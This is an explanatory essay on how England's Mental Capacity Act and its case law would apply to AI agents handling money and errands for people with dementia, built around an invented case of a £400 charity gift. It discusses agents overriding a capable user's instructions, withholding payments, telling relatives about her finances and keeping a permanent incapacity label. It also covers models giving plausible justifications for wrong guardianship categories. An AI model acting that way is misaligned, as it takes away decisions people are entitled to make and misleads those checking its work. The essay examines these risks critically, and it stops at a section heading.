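# Capacity tests and England's best-interests checklist as rules for AI agents acting for people who are losing capacity

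## The Mental Capacity Act and the AI agents it might govern

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs how to tell whether a person can make a particular decision and how others must decide for them when they cannot. Parliament passed it in April 2005, and it came into force in stages during 2007, most of it on 1 October. For most purposes it covers anyone aged 16 or over. Many of the people it concerns have dementia, a learning disability, a brain injury or a severe mental illness, but it also covers people who lack capacity only briefly, such as a patient still confused after an anaesthetic.

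Before the Act, nobody had a general statutory power to make decisions about the care of an adult who could not make them. Doctors and carers relied on the common-law doctrine of necessity, and existing statutes dealt mostly with money. The Act put care, treatment and money under one set of rules. Keegan's (2022) ministerial statement to Parliament, *Liberty Protection Safeguards and Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, described it as a framework for people "who cannot make certain, specific decisions about their own lives". The words "certain, specific" matter because the Act defines capacity as the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. On the same afternoon, a woman may have the capacity to choose her lunch but not to sell her house.

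### The five principles and the people who apply them

Section 1 of the Act contains five principles, and they bind everyone who acts under it:

1. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that the person lacks it.
2. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them decide have failed.
3. An unwise decision does not by itself show that a person is unable to decide.
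4. Whatever others do or decide for a person who lacks capacity must be in that person's best interests.
5. Before acting, the decision-maker must consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the purpose as effectively.

The first three principles, which are the presumption of capacity, the duty to help and the tolerance of unwise choices, protect a person from having a decision taken away. The last two, best interests and regard for less restrictive options, apply only once the decision has passed to someone else. Section 4 then lists what the new decision-maker must consider.

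Short summaries of the Act tend to omit some of its principles. *Young People* (Kinnock, 2025), a written answer to Parliament by the then care minister, covered the presumption of capacity, the duty to help and best interests in two sentences, but left out the rules on unwise decisions and less restrictive options. (It also referred to people over 18, although the Act applies from 16 for most purposes.) Those omissions are forgivable in a short answer. But if someone wrote an AI system's instructions from such a summary, they would include the duty to protect people who lack capacity and omit the rule that an unwise decision does not prove a lack of capacity.

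The Act calls for a decision-maker, who in daily life is usually a carer, nurse or doctor and needs no special appointment. A person who still has capacity can also appoint a decision-maker, called an attorney (not necessarily a lawyer), through a document called a lasting power of attorney. The Court of Protection, which rules on capacity and best interests in England and Wales, can appoint a deputy to make certain decisions for someone who lacks capacity.

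### A Code of Practice from 2007

The Act gives little practical detail. The Code of Practice, statutory guidance published in 2007, supplies it, and attorneys, deputies and anyone acting in a professional capacity must have regard to it. *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, on the specialist legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, points out that no government has ever updated the Code and that it is now "out of date in significant ways".

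In March 2022 the health and justice departments jointly consulted on a new draft Code and on the Liberty Protection Safeguards, a scheme that Parliament enacted in 2019 but no government has yet brought into force. The scheme would replace the present procedure for authorising arrangements that deprive a person without capacity of their liberty, for instance in a care home. Ministers did not take the draft Code forward. On 18 October 2025 the government promised another consultation, to be held in the first half of 2026, in the press release *Improved safeguarding and protections for vulnerable people* (2025). The responses would inform a final Code that reflected changes in case law, legislation, terminology and good practice since 2007, and ministers would lay it before Parliament. In December 2025 Kinnock (2025), in *Mental Capacity*, another written answer, confirmed that the consultation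 would cover a revised Code, but said only that it would take place in 2026.

Then the Supreme Court intervened, in a sense. On 2 June 2026 it overturned its own 2014 test for when someone is deprived of liberty, in a case that lawyers call *AGNI* because the Attorney General for Northern Ireland brought it. Since the new Code was to arrive together with a new liberty scheme, the ruling unsettled the plan for both. The first half of the year ended soon afterwards, and the signs since then are of a delay:

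- In its comment on the ruling, BIHR's *The Supreme Court redefines how the right to liberty applies* (2026), from a human rights charity, still described the consultation as something expected in 2026.
- The health department's own guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), promised further interim guidance on the ruling and made no mention of a new main Code.
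- According to Mondaq's *The Government’s AGNI Response* (2026), the government's immediate priority was to help services apply the ruling, it intended to publish more guidance in the autumn, and it had announced no plans for legislation in response.
- A list of highlights from early November, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *November 2026 Mental Capacity Reports and post-AGNI case tracker* (2026), includes neither a consultation nor a new Code.

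None of this is conclusive, and a list of highlights can leave out things that happened. But most likely, as of December 2026, the 2007 Code is still in force and the consultation on its successor has not yet opened.

This is awkward but manageable for professionals. They must have regard to the Code, but Mental Capacity Law and Policy explains that they can and should depart from it where later case law has made clear what the Act means. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, a London set, maintain an unofficial guide to the most obviously outdated parts. An AI system is in a worse position if its designers give it the Code as a rulebook, because the Code is nearly twenty years old and doesn't indicate which parts have been superseded. The designers therefore need to give it the Act and the later judgments as well, and keep them current, which is a lot of legal work for a product with a simple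 task such as ordering groceries.

The 2026 ruling could also mislead a designer into treating contentment as consent in general. The Supreme Court held that a person who lacks capacity under the Act to consent to their care may still give "valid consent" to confinement. According to the health department's guidance, it is enough that the person is conscious of their surroundings, has a basic level of understanding and can express a view that they accept the situation or are happy with it. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care services in England, explains in its *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) that this notion of valid consent does not apply to consent to care and treatment, and that the Act's requirements have not changed. It would be odd if the notion applied to decisions about money instead. If a user seems pleased with what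 her agent has done with her pension, that does not show she had the capacity to order it.

### Instructions from a user who is losing capacity

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as making payments or sending messages, as well as give answers. OpenAI's Operator agent could fill in web forms and order groceries when it was released in January 2025. Regulators have since begun to treat agents as a matter of consumer protection. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026) reports that the UK's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on protecting people and businesses in an "agentic economy".

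Developers usually aim to build agents that do what their users intend. This assumes that the user can give an instruction that expresses what she wants, check what the agent did, and withdraw the instruction if she changes her mind or sees a mistake. These assumptions go unnoticed when the user is healthy, because she spots small failures, such as a wrong delivery or an odd line on her bank statement, and complains.

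Dementia removes these abilities gradually and at different rates, and there is no reason to expect the ability to give instructions to go first. A person with a failing memory may fluently tell her agent to set up a monthly payment and not remember it a week later. She can still give instructions, but she can no longer check or withdraw this one because she does not know it exists. The payment goes out every month with nobody monitoring it. Each instruction may seem ordinary on its own, and the agent may be carrying out every one correctly.

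Capacity also varies by subject. Someone may manage her weekly shopping well but be unable to make a decision that involves several sums of money over a year. A single setting that switches the agent from "obey the user" to "protect the user" therefore suits the condition poorly. If the agent switches too late, it will have carried out decisions she could not make, and if it switches too early, it will have taken away decisions she could. The harm of switching too early is easy to underrate because no money goes missing, even though the agent has stopped doing as she asks.

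In English law, an ordinary agent's authority generally ends when the person who gave it loses capacity. Parliament created powers of attorney that survive this loss because people needed someone to act for them when it happened. The Mental Capacity Act and its Code of Practice assume throughout that whoever acts is a human being or an organisation of human beings, and neither mentions AI. Applying them to an AI agent therefore means inferring from rules written for people.

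### Mrs A and her agent

An invented case makes the inference easier to test. Mrs A is 76 and has Alzheimer's disease. Her pension is £1,500 a month. An AI agent pays her bills, orders her shopping and answers her messages. For some time she has given £20 a month to an animal charity, and now tells the agent to raise this to £400.

The gift would rise from £240 a year to £4,800, or from a little over 1% of her income to nearly 27%. She would have £1,100 a month left for everything else, down from £1,480. People do live on that, and some people of sound mind give away a quarter of what they have.

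Nothing here settles whether she can make the decision. She may have loved animals all her life and lucidly concluded that she has little else to spend the money on. A fundraising appeal may have frightened her. She may have meant £40, or she may have forgotten that she also asked for an increase last month. The agent reads the same sentence in every case, and it can't tell which case is true even if it knows her diagnosis.

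An AI system might take part in what happens next in broadly three ways, and much depends on which one applies.

The agent might do clerical work for a human decision-maker. It collects a year of bank statements, lists Mrs A's past gifts, writes up the conversation in which someone asked her about the £400, and notes that nobody has yet spoken to her family. A human reads all this, judges whether she has capacity and, if she does not, decides about the gift.

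The system might advise on what Mrs A would want. It would go through her letters, messages and past donations and estimate, for example, that she would probably have wished to give more than £20 but far less than £400. The human decision-maker still decides, and may think the estimate worthless. But unlike a clerical tool's output, the estimate is a claim about Mrs A's mind.

Or the system might both decide and act. It judges whether she can make the decision, settles on £400, £20 or some other sum, and sends the money without a human checking its conclusion first.

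The same software could do all of this, so the arrangements differ in who makes the final judgement. They also overlap in practice. If an attorney approves every recommendation without reading it, the software is nominally an adviser but is actually making the decisions. Clerical work can influence decisions too, because whoever prepares a summary chooses what goes into it, and omitting one old letter about animals might change the outcome.

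Mrs A's agent is closer to the third arrangement than its makers probably intended. They built it to carry out instructions, and presumably nobody asked it to assess her capacity. But it must now respond to her instruction about the charity. If it sends the £400, it treats her as able to make this decision, in line with the Act's presumption of capacity. If it holds the money back, or sends £20 as before, it replaces her choice with its own, at least for the month. If it asks her daughter, it discloses her finances to someone she may not have wanted to tell.

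## Testing whether a person can make a decision

A human who received Mrs A's instruction instead of the agent would have a legal test to apply. Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, she lacks capacity for a decision if, when it has to be made, she can't make it herself because her mind or brain is impaired or not working as it should. Under section 3, she is unable to make the decision if she can't understand the relevant information, can't retain it, can't use or weigh it, or can't communicate her decision.

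In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the Supreme Court described three tests of capacity that Parliament could have chosen. Under an outcome test, capacity depends on what a person decides, so anyone who rejects conventional wisdom counts as incapable. Under a status test, it depends on a category such as age or diagnosis, as with the rule that nobody under 18 can vote. Under a functional test, it depends on how the person makes the particular decision. The Mental Capacity Act broadly takes the functional approach.

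Unfortunately, the other two tests are much easier to program. An alert that flags any payment twenty times larger than usual is an outcome test, and a user profile that lists "Alzheimer's disease" could easily be used for a status test. Either the payment or the diagnosis might be a good reason to look more closely, and the Act doesn't forbid that. But it doesn't allow anyone to treat a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise, or to conclude that a person lacks capacity merely because of a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions about the person's capacity.

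None of the court cases below involved software, so what they imply for Mrs A's agent is a matter of inference.

### Naming the decision and listing the information

*JB* sets the order of the questions, which comes down to four steps:

1. Name the decision.
2. List the information relevant to it, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or the other, or of not deciding.
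3. Ask whether the person can understand, retain, and use or weigh that information, and can communicate a choice.
4. If not, ask whether an impairment of, or disturbance in, the mind or brain is the cause.

Whoever claims that a person lacks capacity has to prove that this is more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. If the evidence is evenly divided, the person still makes the decision. The claim also fails if the claimant can't show that all practicable steps were first taken to help the person decide.

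The result in *JB* depended largely on how the courts described the decision being tested. JB, an autistic man, wanted to have sexual relations with women. An expert found that he understood the mechanics, the possibility of pregnancy and the risk of disease, but thought that a woman who had once said yes could not change her mind. The first judge asked whether JB could *consent to* sexual relations, and did not count the other person's consent as relevant information. The Court of Appeal asked whether he could decide to *engage in* them. On that wording, the relevant information included the fact that the other person must be able to consent and must consent throughout, which JB did not understand. The Supreme Court agreed, and held that foreseeable consequences include consequences for other people.

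Mrs A is deciding whether to raise her monthly gift to an animal charity from £20 to £400 until she says otherwise, which would bring the cost to £4,800 a year. "Whether to give £400 to an animal charity" would describe only a single payment, and "whether she can manage her money" is a different question and far too wide. *PC & NC v City of York Council* (2013), a case summary by the London barristers 39 Essex Chambers, quotes a judge who called the powers of the Court of Protection "invasive and draconian". He thought it might be necessary to tie the question to a specific decision to keep those powers from reaching further than they need to. The Court of Appeal agreed with his approach, and thought it unnecessary to sort decisions into "domains". An agent with one permission for "finance" and another for "health" relies on such domains, and would need to draw much narrower distinctions.

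The list of relevant information follows from the wording. For the larger gift it would probably include:

- which charity gets the money, and that she gets nothing back
- that £400 leaves her account every month until she stops it
- that she would have £1,100 a month left instead of £1,480, and roughly what that has to pay for
- that she could give a smaller sum, or leave the gift at £20.

According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Guidance Note* (2026), the courts have indicated what information is relevant to very many types of decision, and the note collects their guidance on some of the most common health and welfare decisions. Where such guidance exists, a developer would do better to start from it than to have a language model write a new list of relevant information for every payment.

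There is also a limit to how long the list can be. The Supreme Court said in *JB* that requiring a person to envisage more consequences than people with full capacity do, or to analyse them in more detail, would detract from her autonomy. Mrs A doesn't have to know how the charity spends its income or what inflation will do to her pension, since most donors don't know these things either. A model told to be thorough could easily list twenty considerations and then find that she had missed eight. But under the Code of Practice, understanding is even more important when a decision could have serious or grave consequences. If £1,100 would not cover her rent and heating, that fact belongs at the top of the list.

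### Understanding, weighing and deciding unwisely

Two qualifications in section 3 are important for someone with Alzheimer's disease. A person counts as able to understand if she can follow an explanation suited to her circumstances, such as one that uses simple language or visual aids. She can also have capacity even if she retains the information for only a short time, so a decision Mrs A makes on Monday may be valid even if she has forgotten the conversation by Thursday.

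Using or weighing information is harder to observe. The Supreme Court accepted that a person may understand the nature and effects of a decision while a mental disability prevents her from using what she understands. A test of recall alone will miss this, because she might repeat every figure correctly and still be unable to use any of them to make her choice.

This is also the step where assessors can most easily let their own opinion of the result affect their judgment. If the person reaches a bad answer, it is tempting to say that she can't have weighed things properly. That temptation was very strong in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (MacDonald, 2015). C had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt and refused the dialysis she needed. One of her consultants put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85% to 95%, although it was falling with time. Without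 dialysis she was likely to die within five to ten days. The hospital asked the court to declare that she lacked capacity.

After hearing three psychiatrists and one of C's daughters, the judge decided that on balance C had capacity, and dismissed the application. He called the case finely balanced, and the extract in Mental Health Law Online's *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015) shows that he framed his conclusion in terms of the hospital's evidence, which had not satisfied him that she lacked capacity. He repeated another judge's warning against allowing "the tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity". A refusal is not evidence of incapacity merely because it will be fatal or because others think it illogical or immoral. Since this principle covers refusing dialysis, it certainly covers donating to an animal charity.

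MacDonald also described C's life in some detail, including her four marriages, her attachment to a "sparkly" lifestyle and her long-standing refusal to contemplate growing old. 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015) defends this as a proper attempt to examine her whole personality in order to assess her capacity. An agent with years of someone's messages could supply similar material. If Mrs A had written that she would rather help animals than leave money behind, her £400 gift would look less like confusion. A gift that doesn't match the record is much weaker evidence of confusion. It shows only that something has changed, and people of full capacity take up new causes at 76.

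### The causal link

The leading case on the last step is the City of York case. In 2006 PC, a woman with a learning disability, married NC, who was serving 13 years for serious sexual offences. She believed he was innocent. As his release approached, the local authority went to court to stop them living together. The first judge accepted that she had capacity to marry, but held that she could not understand or weigh the risk her husband posed, and that this inability "significantly relates" to her impairment.

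The Court of Appeal overturned the decision for two reasons, as 39 Essex Chambers explain. First, the Act requires the inability to be "because of" the impairment, which is a stronger link than "referable to" or "significantly relates to". That link tends to weaken if an assessor starts with the diagnosis and then looks for an inability, which is why the question about the decision comes first. Second, PC had capacity in every other area of her life except conducting litigation, so the judge had to explain why her disability removed this one ability and left the others intact. He had not done so, and the evidence to support such an explanation was lacking. The court also accepted that there is a space between an unwise decision and one that a person lacks the capacity to make, and that autonomy operates within that space.

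For Mrs A, this means that a poor grasp of the figures would not be the end of the matter. A persuasive caller, a frightening appeal or plain impatience could each lead her to brush them aside. None of these is an impairment of the mind or brain, and if one of them is the real cause, the Act gives nobody the power to decide for her. (The law on fraud or undue influence might still help.)

An agent is badly placed to tell whether the disease or the caller is responsible. It has a record of what she typed and bought, and if her profile contains a diagnosis, it can attribute every odd thing she does to that. Telling the two causes apart usually takes a conversation in person, and sometimes a clinical examination.

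### The grocery order and the £400 gift

The test is hardly needed for Mrs A's weekly shopping. She needs to understand what is in the basket, roughly what it costs, and that it will be delivered to her home. She has to remember this only while she chooses, and the worst foreseeable consequence is that she orders too much food. The agent should presume she has capacity and place the order.

Even if she lacked capacity, it would make little difference. Under section 7 of the Act, a person who lacks capacity to contract must still pay a reasonable price for necessary goods, meaning goods suitable to her condition in life and to her actual requirements at the time. Ordinary food would normally qualify, but a fifth identical delivery in one week probably would not. By then, the fact that her fridge is full has become relevant information, and the agent can tell her.

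Someone needs to talk to Mrs A about the gift and ask her to explain the plan in her own words, since "yes, that's right" in reply to a leading question is very weak evidence. If she says that she will have £1,100 left, that her bills come to £800, and that she has nobody to leave money to and would like the animals to have it, she has understood the information and used it. The £400 should then go out, whatever her daughter might think. If she says the charity will return the money at Christmas, and still says so after two patient explanations, she may be unable to understand that this is a gift. The cause would still be uncertain, because a dishonest caller may have told her that the money would be returned.

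An agent could do parts of this competently, such as showing her the figures, asking open questions and keeping a verbatim record of her answers. But it can't know whether someone else in the room is dictating those answers, and it can't safely infer from fluent answers that she has weighed the information. It also shouldn't hold this conversation before every payment. In *JB* the court quoted an earlier judgment that to assess capacity afresh for every prospective sexual partner would be "a great intrusion into P's private life". Payments are less intimate, but a user who had to pass a test before each one, even for a birthday present, would keep little of her independence.

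### The four abilities and the MacCAT-T

Clinicians have tried to make such conversations more uniform. The best-known framework, by the American researchers Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso, divides decision-making capacity into four abilities. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, used the interview based on it, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment or MacCAT-T, which scores each ability separately:

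- understanding the information that the doctor has disclosed (0 to 6 points)
- appreciating what it means for one's own situation (0 to 4)
- reasoning about the consequences of the options and comparing them (0 to 8)
- expressing a choice (0 to 2).

The MacCAT-T's four scores resemble the test in section 3 of the Act but don't match it exactly. The Act also covers understanding and expressing a choice, and its "use or weigh" requirement seems to cover most of reasoning and at least some of appreciation. The MacCAT-T doesn't score retention separately, but patients must remember the information long enough to repeat it to earn the points for understanding. The scores also don't identify the cause of any difficulty, so after a poor result an English assessor would still have to show that an impairment of the mind or brain caused it.

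Vossberg and colleagues point out that the instrument has no validated cut-off scores for separating capable patients from incapable ones, and that its creators did not intend the scores to settle whether a patient has capacity. It therefore gives developers no number at which an AI agent should stop following a person's instructions.

Their results also give little support to the idea that early Alzheimer's disease removes capacity entirely. They interviewed 30 patients with early-stage disease and 30 people without dementia about a hypothetical treatment. After adjustment for age, sex and education, the groups differed only on understanding, where the patients averaged 5.08 out of 6 and the controls 5.50. With 30 people in each group, the study could have missed real differences in the other abilities, but the groups' scores must still overlap a great deal. Among the patients, a standard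 rating of dementia severity correlated strongly with understanding (−0.66) but only weakly with appreciation (−0.20) and reasoning (−0.29). On these figures, knowing how advanced Mrs A's disease is would help somewhat in judging whether she can follow an explanation of the gift, but much less in judging whether she can weigh it.

### How far assessors agree

In practice, any AI system that tests capacity has to be trained on clinicians' judgements or checked against them, and clinicians may disagree. Marson and colleagues examined this problem in studies of 1997 and 2000 by comparing physicians' judgements of the same people with Alzheimer's disease, and it persists. A later review, *Research involving subjects with Alzheimer's disease in Italy*, reports that physicians may frequently disagree about competence, particularly in mild to moderate dementia. People at that stage are the most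 likely to still be giving instructions to an agent.

*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) studied 195 consecutive patients on an internal medicine ward in a Swiss hospital. Thirty-eight were unconscious or had severe cognitive impairment, and a senior psychiatrist judged another 14 incapable of consenting. Experienced clinicians identified 57.1% of the patients the psychiatrist judged incapable and 96.5% of those the psychiatrist judged capable. A scored questionnaire did worse, identifying 35.7% of the incapable patients and 91.6% of the capable ones. The experienced clinicians' usual mistake was therefore to miss incapacity. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been the psychiatrist's, since the study had no higher standard to check those judgments against.

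Lack of training may explain part of the disagreement. In *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia*, Poppe, Elger and colleagues (2020) cite studies showing that physicians often have too little training for this task. The trial *Project DECIDE II* should provide more evidence. Its protocol includes comparing how dementia care managers judge recorded conversations with how physicians and psychotherapists judge the same recordings.

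Disagreement between doctors limits what "accuracy" can mean for an AI system. If two competent doctors would disagree about whether Mrs A has capacity, a model does not get the answer right just by agreeing with one of them.

### Three language models and 234 court referrals

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current language models reproduce expert opinion. The study used the files of 234 adults whom Turkish civil courts had referred to one hospital between 2018 and 2024. A board of three specialists, in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology, had examined each person and recommended one of five outcomes under the Turkish Civil Code. Two forensic specialists who had not seen the board's conclusions wrote an anonymous summary of each file, leaving out phrases that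 would reveal the outcome.

In December 2025 and January 2026 the researchers gave each summary to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with the text of the relevant articles, and asked for one category and a short justification. They repeated the whole exercise about a month later. The table's four outcome rows give the share of the board's cases in each category that the model put in the same category. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

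| | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 82.5% | 86.3% | 79.5% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Article 405, full guardianship (154 cases) | 97.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| No guardianship (34) | 91.2% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Article 429, legal adviser (18) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 16.7% |
| Article 408, guardianship at the person's request (27) | 29.6% | 29.6% | 22.2% |
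| Same answer a month later | 94% | 97% | 94% |

The remaining case fell under Article 406, which covers extravagance and addiction, and all three models got it right. The differences in their error rates were not statistically significant.

One model matched the board's recommendations in 86.3% of cases without any contact with the patients, but answering "full guardianship" every time would have matched 65.8%. Based on the study's breakdown by diagnosis, a simple rule would have matched 78% to 80%, about as often as the weakest model. The rule recommends no guardianship for people without a documented diagnosis, a legal adviser for people with mild intellectual disability, and full guardianship for everyone else. It has an advantage over the models because it was chosen after seeing the board's recommendations. Even so, a model could score highly here while judging people largely by status,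 and the board's own recommendations closely followed diagnosis.

The models frequently chose Article 405 for cases that belonged under Article 408, which lets adults who can't manage their affairs because of old age, disability, inexperience or serious illness *ask* to be placed under guardianship. Article 408 legally depends on that request, but the hospital's records did not systematically show whether the person had made one, so the summaries left it out. Aydogan and colleagues attribute the weak results to both the missing request and the models' difficulty in weighing partly preserved abilities. Their data don't show how much each contributed. Newer models may well weigh those abilities better, but they still couldn't infer a request that wasn't recorded.

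They rightly treat the error as serious, since it replaces a measure the person chose with one that others impose. Their safety check barely detected it, though, so a model can evidently write an acceptable justification for the wrong category. The three models together got 59 of 81 answers on Article 408 wrong, but specialists flagged only 4 of 702 model outputs for recommending full guardianship without clear justification or for neglecting less restrictive alternatives.

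A bigger obstacle to applying any of this in England is that the Turkish categories are legal statuses, which cover a person's affairs in general or a fixed list of transactions. But the Mental Capacity Act's test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. Even a model that matched the board in all 234 cases would not have determined whether any of these people could decide on a particular gift. The closest category to Mrs A's situation is probably Article 429, which requires a legal adviser to be consulted on certain acts, including donations. Two of the three models recognised 3 of the 18 Article 429 cases.

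### AI in the written assessment

A more modest use of AI is to have software do the paperwork while a human makes the judgement. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) accepts AI transcription of interviews, but calls any further reliance on AI to complete an assessment of capacity or best interests "profoundly problematic", even with humans in the loop. It adds that relying on AI-assisted material carries significant legal risks, especially for anyone who doesn't disclose it, until the courts have ruled on such material and in particular on the form used to report a capacity assessment to the Court of Protection.

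They were responding to *Scribe and prejudice?*, a report on transcription tools in social care by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Much of the report concerns children's services, but it also covers adult social care. It found that social workers take full responsibility for what the tools produce, but differ widely on how reliable the tools are and what checking is necessary. In one instance that 39 Essex Chambers quote, a tool's summary indicated suicidal ideation in a client who, according to the social worker, had never mentioned it.

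One anecdote can't establish an error rate, and no court has to follow the editors' view, although they are experienced lawyers. But the error in that example occurred in a summary, which most people would think of as clerical work, so the editors' caution may not be excessive even though professionals have always had secretaries. The York case depended on whether the judge had spelled out why PC could not make this one decision. If a model drafts those reasons and a tired social worker signs them, the court may read reasons that nobody had when the decision was made. A verbatim transcript of Mrs A's answers carries less of that risk, and the person who spoke to her can check it against memory.

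### Why a good test can be wrong half the time

Suppose that someone nevertheless builds a good test, which correctly identifies 90% of the decisions for which a person lacks capacity (its sensitivity) and 90% of those for which she has it (its specificity). Suppose also that capacity is absent in 10% of the decisions that the test examines. Out of 1,000 decisions:

- Capacity is absent in 100, and the test detects 90 of them.
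- Capacity is present in 900, and the test wrongly reports incapacity in 90 of them.

The test has reported incapacity 180 times and been wrong in 90. In general, where *p* is the proportion of decisions for which capacity is absent, the chance that a finding of incapacity is correct is

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

which here is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. The law does not decide capacity by formula, and a real assessor would have other evidence. But 50% is exactly the point at which the balance of probabilities is not met. If the test result were all that anyone knew, Mrs A would keep her decision.

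This problem occurred on the Swiss ward. Excluding the 38 patients with obvious incapacity leaves 157, of whom 14 (about 9%) lacked capacity. The percentages that Fassassi and colleagues report imply that the questionnaire identified 5 of those 14 and wrongly flagged 12 of the 143 capable patients, so 12 of its 17 findings of incapacity were wrong. By the same calculation, 5 of the experienced clinicians' 13 findings of incapacity were wrong.

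How far a finding of incapacity can be trusted therefore depends on how common incapacity is where the test is used. In *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy*, 24.6% of 114 patients showed some degree of incapacity in a structured interview. At that rate, the imaginary test would be right about three times in four when it reported incapacity. In the Turkish sample, the board recommended guardianship for about 78% and a legal adviser for another 8%, so there were few people for whom the test could raise a false alarm. Incapacity may be far rarer among the requests seen by an agent that screens every payment. If Mrs A lacks capacity for 1% of the things she asks for, the same test would be wrong in 99 of every 108 findings of incapacity, and repeating it would not help much if it tends to make the same mistakes. It would be much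 better to use such a test only on the occasional instruction that already gives cause for concern, and to treat a positive result as a reason for a person to talk to her.

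## One decision at one moment, and capacity that comes and goes

Even a sound finding that Mrs A could not decide about her gift on Tuesday evening would show very little about whether she could decide on Wednesday morning. Section 2 of the Act limits such a finding to one "matter" and to "the material time", which is when someone has to make the decision. The impairment may be permanent or temporary. A high fever can take away a person's capacity for a day, and other people's power to decide for her ends when the fever passes.

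Capacity is assessed for one decision at one moment, which rules out a standing label. If an agent stores "user lacks capacity" after one bad evening and relies on that note for every later request, it treats a finding about one decision as a fact about the person. It also stops checking whether the user has capacity, so it can't discover that the label is wrong.

Courts can't follow the rule perfectly either, because a judge sees a case on a few days and the order has to work on all the others. Henke (2025), in *Darlington Borough Council v AW & Ors*, quotes the Supreme Court's answer in *JB*, which is that a court ordinarily makes a "general forward-looking assessment" at the date of the hearing and qualifies it if there is evidence that capacity fluctuates. It is much less clear how the assessment should be qualified. *Fluctuating capacity the longitudinal approach and practical dilemmas*,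 an article from Landmark Chambers, another London set of barristers, cites a 2017 report in which the Law Commission accepted that the Act does not expressly deal with fluctuating capacity. The Code suggests choosing the time of day when the person is most alert, but it doesn't explain how to assess someone who must make the same sort of decision repeatedly.

### When the same decision keeps coming back

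CDM was 64 and had a personality disorder and diabetes so unstable that she had lost a leg below the knee. She had to decide every day what to eat, whether to let a nurse test her blood and whether to accept insulin, and sometimes whether to go to hospital. In 2018, the first judge to hear her case found that her capacity fluctuated. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity* reports that he held she had capacity when her decisions were appropriate and lacked it when they were "manifestly inappropriate". This is very close to the outcome test that Parliament rejected, because a carer who applied it could find that someone lacked capacity just by disapproving of their decision.

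Judging each decision separately did not protect her very well. When the care home called an ambulance, the crew assessed her and left if they thought she had capacity to refuse. In October 2018 she had been vomiting for two days and was barely responsive, with blood sugar too high to record. A crew had come the day before and left without her.

When the case returned to court, Newton (2019) had to decide in *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* whether managing diabetes was one "macro-decision" or a long series of "micro-decisions". The psychologist Alison Beck argued that nobody could sensibly assess whether CDM had capacity to eat a carrot, because its effect depended on what she had eaten before and would eat next. Beck also asked whether someone who managed each small decision nine times out of ten should count as able to manage the disease. The arithmetic supports her point, at least if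 one bad decision can undo the good ones. A person who gets each of five linked daily decisions right 90% of the time gets all five right on 59% of days (0.9⁵) and makes no errors in only 2.5% of weeks (0.9³⁵).

The Official Solicitor, who represented CDM, objected that a global approach could take away decisions she was able to make, and that the Code says capacity should be assessed for the specific decision at the time. As a compromise, he proposed assessing her capacity separately for diet, blood tests, ordinary treatment and life-saving treatment. Newton rejected this because diet, testing, insulin and hospital admission depended on one another. He treated them as a single global decision, which he found CDM lacked capacity to make. He accepted that she might sometimes have capacity for a micro-decision, but on his approach "the issue of fluctuating capacity simply does not arise".

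He also insisted that the ruling depended on CDM's own circumstances and declined to draw parallels with other patients. A review article, *Fluctuating capacity*, nevertheless offers the distinction between micro- and macro-decisions for routine clinical practice. This seems a bit hasty, given how much the ruling relied on two experts' evidence about one woman.

Sir Mark Hedley reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *Cheshire West and Chester Council v PWK* (2019), which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity* quotes at length. PWK was a young man who might well have had capacity when relaxed but often lost it when anxious, and many things made him anxious. Hedley distinguished isolated acts, such as making a will, from the continuing management of one's affairs, where demands may be unpredictable and sometimes urgent. Taking what others have called a "longitudinal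 view", he found that PWK lacked capacity in every area before the court, including where he lived, his money and the use of his car.

Hedley acknowledged that on this view "the starting point is incapacity", but he looked to the duties that apply afterwards to protect PWK. The closer PWK was to capacity at the moment of a decision, the more weight his views must carry. Because he might regain capacity, no decision made for him should be "beyond change".

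*A Local Authority v PG* (2023) concerned a 34-year-old woman with a learning disability, autism and a trauma-related mental illness, who lost capacity when she became anxious or distressed. The judge, Lieven, considered an order telling staff when to treat PG as incapable, but concluded that it would be "close to impossible for care workers to operate". Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity* recounts that Lieven feared whether PG was treated as having capacity might depend on which worker was present and how much of an episode that worker had seen. Lieven declared that PG lacked capacity to make decisions about her care and her contact with others, but told the care workers to protect PG's autonomy as far as possible and to interfere only as much as her safety required.

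Courts still use this approach. In the Court of Protection's *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor* (2025), Cobb considered a 31-year-old woman known as Stitch. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, she sometimes explained her reasoning about her home and care well enough to suggest capacity, but at other times showed a marked lack of understanding. Cobb looked at her capacity over time and found that she lacked it for decisions about both.

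### The case against the longer view

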